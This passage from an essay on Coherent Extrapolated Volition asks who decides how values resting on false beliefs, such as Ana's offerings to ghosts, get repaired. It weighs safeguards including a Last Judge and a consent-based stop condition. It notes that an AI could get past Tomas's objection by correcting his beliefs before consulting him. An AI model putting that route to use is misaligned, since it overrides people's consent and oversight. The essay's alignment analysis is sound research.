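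The same commenter thought the AI should also respect how people come to trust new beliefs. If an AI believes that the Moon is made of blue cheese and you don't trust it on this, you won't trust its plans either, even if it has your values exactly right. The commenter therefore wanted the AI to start from your own way of weighing evidence, in the form you would endorse. They argued that this loses nothing, because if you would trust the AI's better methods, an AI that starts from your way of weighing evidence will come to trust them too. Ana would then learn about ghosts for reasons she accepts, which partly answers the complaint that the AI states the truth in its own terms.

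Wentworth agreed that people's views about such cases matter, but expected to need them less often. He thinks there is probably a general method for matching a person's concepts to an AI's, and that it could return an error for something like a ghost instead of a bad match. That would improve on de Blanc's procedure, which gives every state of the new model a number. The error would also signal when the AI should look for Ana's endorsed way of dealing with a loss. Wentworth says there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors.

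Learning endorsed repairs seems the best of the proposals, because it uses something people already do, often well. It helps less when the loss is bigger than any the person has been through. The fictitious great-uncle was a small loss to Ana's family, and she may not want to treat her grandmother the same way. The AI would have to decide whether the two cases are alike. It would also have to know which of her endorsements to trust, since she might approve of the toast only because everyone else did.

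### Being wiser about wisdom

Perhaps Ana could choose which endorsements count. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" allows for this. Yudkowsky explains that the dynamic checks whether Fred wants a given desire to be part of his volition before it works out what his volition wants. Ana will certainly say yes to her wish concerning ghosts if she is asked before the dynamic corrects her, but she may say no if she is asked afterwards. She could have an opinion about which Ana to ask, but the dynamic would need to decide which Ana should give that opinion.

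Yudkowsky recognizes that a standard can't define itself. If "flongy" is a nonsense word, becoming flongier can't be a step in working out what it means. But an AI could work out how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. It could then ask a version of you who is wiser by that definition for a second one, and repeat the process while tracking the growing distance from your current self. He compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your current self, because your volition can't reach down and lift you up.

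The process may settle down, but where it settles can depend on where it began. Let w be the weight that the dynamic gives to what Ana's elders taught her, from 0 for none to 1 for complete trust. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an Ana extrapolated with weight w would choose this weight for the next round:

3w² − 2w³

If the programmers start at 0.6, Ana chooses 0.648, then about 0.716, and keeps going towards 1. If they start at 0.4, she chooses 0.352, then about 0.284, and keeps going towards 0. She would no longer want to change the weight if it reached either limit. Whether she keeps her duty to the dead therefore probably depends on the starting weight, which the programmers picked, even though she chose every later weight herself.

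In some processes, Ana would choose the same weight wherever she started, so the programmers' first guess wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky allows that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, or might all lead to much the same place. He doesn't mind several endpoints as long as each is a nice place to live. He also admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Some dependence on the programmers' choices may be acceptable when choosing a future, since people have never controlled everything that shaped theirs. But because of that dependence, iterating alone can't show that a repair was Ana's.

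### Changing the AI's concepts

One way to test whether the AI decides the repair is to run the extrapolation again with the same people but different concepts in the AI. If the repair changes, the AI at least partly decided it. This test is a new proposal and does not come from Yudkowsky or his critics.

Write D(m, s, k) for the repair that results from a person's mind m, the programmers' starting rules s, and the AI's stock of concepts k. The test compares two AIs whose concepts differ but predict observations equally well:

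D(m, s, k₁) and D(m, s, k₂)

The first AI conceives of a person as a living body, so it concludes that Ana's grandmother no longer exists. The second conceives of a person as a pattern that can partly exist, so it concludes that a small part of her grandmother continues in Ana's memories and habits. Neither AI is mistaken about any physical fact. If Ana drops her value when the first AI extrapolates her but turns to remembrance when the second does, then her mind and the programmers' rules were not enough to determine the outcome.

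The AIs must be equally accurate, because one that believed in ghosts would produce a different result through ordinary error. Each should also run several times, in case the repair varies by chance. It would be better to compare what the AIs would do, such as how much incense they would buy, than how they describe Ana's wish, since different descriptions can amount to the same thing.

If the repair stays the same when the AI's concepts change, that doesn't prove Ana made it. The programmers may have built in a rule that turns every wish about the dead into a wish for remembrance, and changing the AI's concepts might not affect the result. Telling these cases apart requires two more tests, one that changes the person and one that changes the starting rules.

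| What settles the repair | Change the person | Change the starting rules | Change the AI's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's mind | Can change | Same | Same |
| A built-in rule of remembrance | Same | Changes | Same |
| The AI's idea of what a person is | Same | Same | Changes |

These are the pure cases. In practice, all three changes might affect the result, and it would be useful to know how often each one did.

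It's fair to object that influencing something isn't the same as deciding it. Yudkowsky points out that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could have a huge effect on the future, and nobody would say the bird had decided anything. Similarly, a small difference in concepts might sway Ana without the AI having chosen for her. But the test would still have shown that her mind didn't settle the matter, so it would be misleading to say "this is what Ana would want." Unlike the bird, the AI's concepts could also sway millions of former believers in the same direction.

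A crude version would be possible now, by giving several AI systems the same long interview with a person who has lost a belief and asking each what that person would want. But agreement would be weak evidence, because systems trained on much the same human writing may share both concepts and mistakes.

### What a Last Judge could catch

Several safeguards might stop a bad repair whoever made it. The best known is the Last Judge, a person chosen by the programmers for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky isn't sure that CEV needs one. He allows the programmers an off switch but forbids them to adjust a running extrapolation until they like the result. Arbital describes a drastic way to enforce this, in which the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only that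 the judge refused.

The judge's job is hard because, Yudkowsky argues, any good future will contain something shocking, just as Americans in 1800 would have found much to horrify them in America in 2000. A judge who rejected everything shocking would block good futures because they offend the values of the past. Looking at a simulated future may also be dangerous, since it could contain things that manipulate the viewer's mind.

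A Last Judge could prevent a catastrophe. If the AI had decided that a world full of smoke was the nearest thing to a world of contented ghosts, the judge would presumably notice. But a single yes or no is much less useful for choosing among ordinary repairs. Suppose people valued 20 things that don't exist, and each of those values had three reasonable repairs. Picking one of the 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations would take about 31.7 bits of information, and the judge supplies one. Yudkowsky would also let the programmers have about three attempts at defining CEV, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but almost all the choosing would still happen inside the extrapolation.

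The judge also has beliefs about what exists, and these could affect the judgment. A judge who believed in ghosts might reject a good future because nobody in it fed the dead, while one who had never cared about ghosts might not notice that Ana's duty was missing.

Arbital describes another check, in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, and let the second group approve or reject the first result. This could catch a difference between the contributors' values and everybody else's, but not a mistake in the method of repair, because the AI would use the same method on the contributors. If the AI wrongly turned every wish about the dead into a wish for remembrance, the extrapolated contributors would want remembrance too, and would see nothing odd in the result.

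### A machine without a soul

Yudkowsky also describes a safeguard that doesn't require a judge. The AI might learn to predict people successfully and then predict that they wouldn't want "a mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them. He says the attempt should then fail early, visibly and harmlessly. He thinks this requires no special code, because a dynamic that does what people want will stop if they want it to stop.

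Suppose Tomas objects to CEV on these grounds, and suppose souls don't exist. His objection is then another value that rests on a false ontology, and its effect depends on when the AI consults him. If the AI asks him as he is now, he says no. If it first corrects his belief about souls, which he didn't want a machine to do, he may no longer have a reason to refuse, and the AI carries on.

His objection could survive in another form if he decided that he had really wanted a being that can suffer and die to make such judgments, since an AI might still not be such a being. Or he might reason that if nobody has a soul, lacking one can't disqualify a machine any more than it disqualifies his doctor. The AI would have to work out which he would think, and in doing so it would already be doing what he had asked it not to do.

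The safeguard is reliable only if the AI asks for permission before it corrects anybody's beliefs. But people would then be deciding on the basis of their current mistakes, and enough of them might block the correction for reasons they would later find embarrassing. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether the current Tomas or the better-informed one has to agree. For most purposes, Yudkowsky wants the better-informed person to prevail. Consent may be an exception, because people normally give it before a procedure that will change their minds, and a surgeon can't justify operating without it by predicting that the patient will be grateful afterwards.

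### Leaving it to Ana

The AI could also tell Ana what it knows, keep the diary and photographs safe, and wait for her to decide. This would follow the rule that a young AI shouldn't guess when a volition is too chaotic. It would also fit Yudkowsky's hopes for CEV, which he wants to give people "emergency first aid" and a breathing space in which to grow up. He writes that people should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated volitions for them, and he expects direct voting to take over once people's decisions no longer conflict so badly with what they would want.

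If Ana decides for herself, the decision is clearly hers. She can talk to her cousins, try life without the offerings for a month, and change her mind. She will actually grieve, so nobody has to predict how. Her decision might be worse than the one an extrapolated Ana would make after fifty years, but she could learn from it.

Someone still has to tell Ana that ghosts don't exist. If the AI tells her, it chooses the words and the moment, and its concepts can influence her as easily as they can influence a model of her. It could give her several descriptions and explain how they differ, which a hidden extrapolation wouldn't do. Yudkowsky guesses that it would hurt people if the AI argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, and he would like it to "shut up and help". But if the AI says nothing about ghosts, Ana will keep making offerings because of a mistake it could have corrected.

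Some decisions can't wait for everyone to finish thinking. Builders who want to put a road through a graveyard need an answer this year. In such cases, it matters whether people can reverse what the AI does. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, offers a partial example. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it during the current period of AI development, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because its beliefs or values could be mistaken. Claude isn't extrapolating humanity's volition, but if an AI that did so accepted correction in this way, people could try a repair and later undo it. A Last Judge, by contrast, gives one verdict before the AI starts running permanently.

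If repairs are left to individuals, somebody must also decide who can make them. Yudkowsky rejects a starting procedure that gives each person their own wish, partly because the programmers would have to permanently define what counts as an individual and how individuals affect one another. He mentions infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. Suppose Ana's mother has Alzheimer's and asks every evening whether the dead have eaten. She can't revise her wish, because by the next evening she has forgotten what she was told. Ana could decide for her, as families do now, and might well keep lighting the incense for her mother's sake after Ana herself had stopped believing in it.
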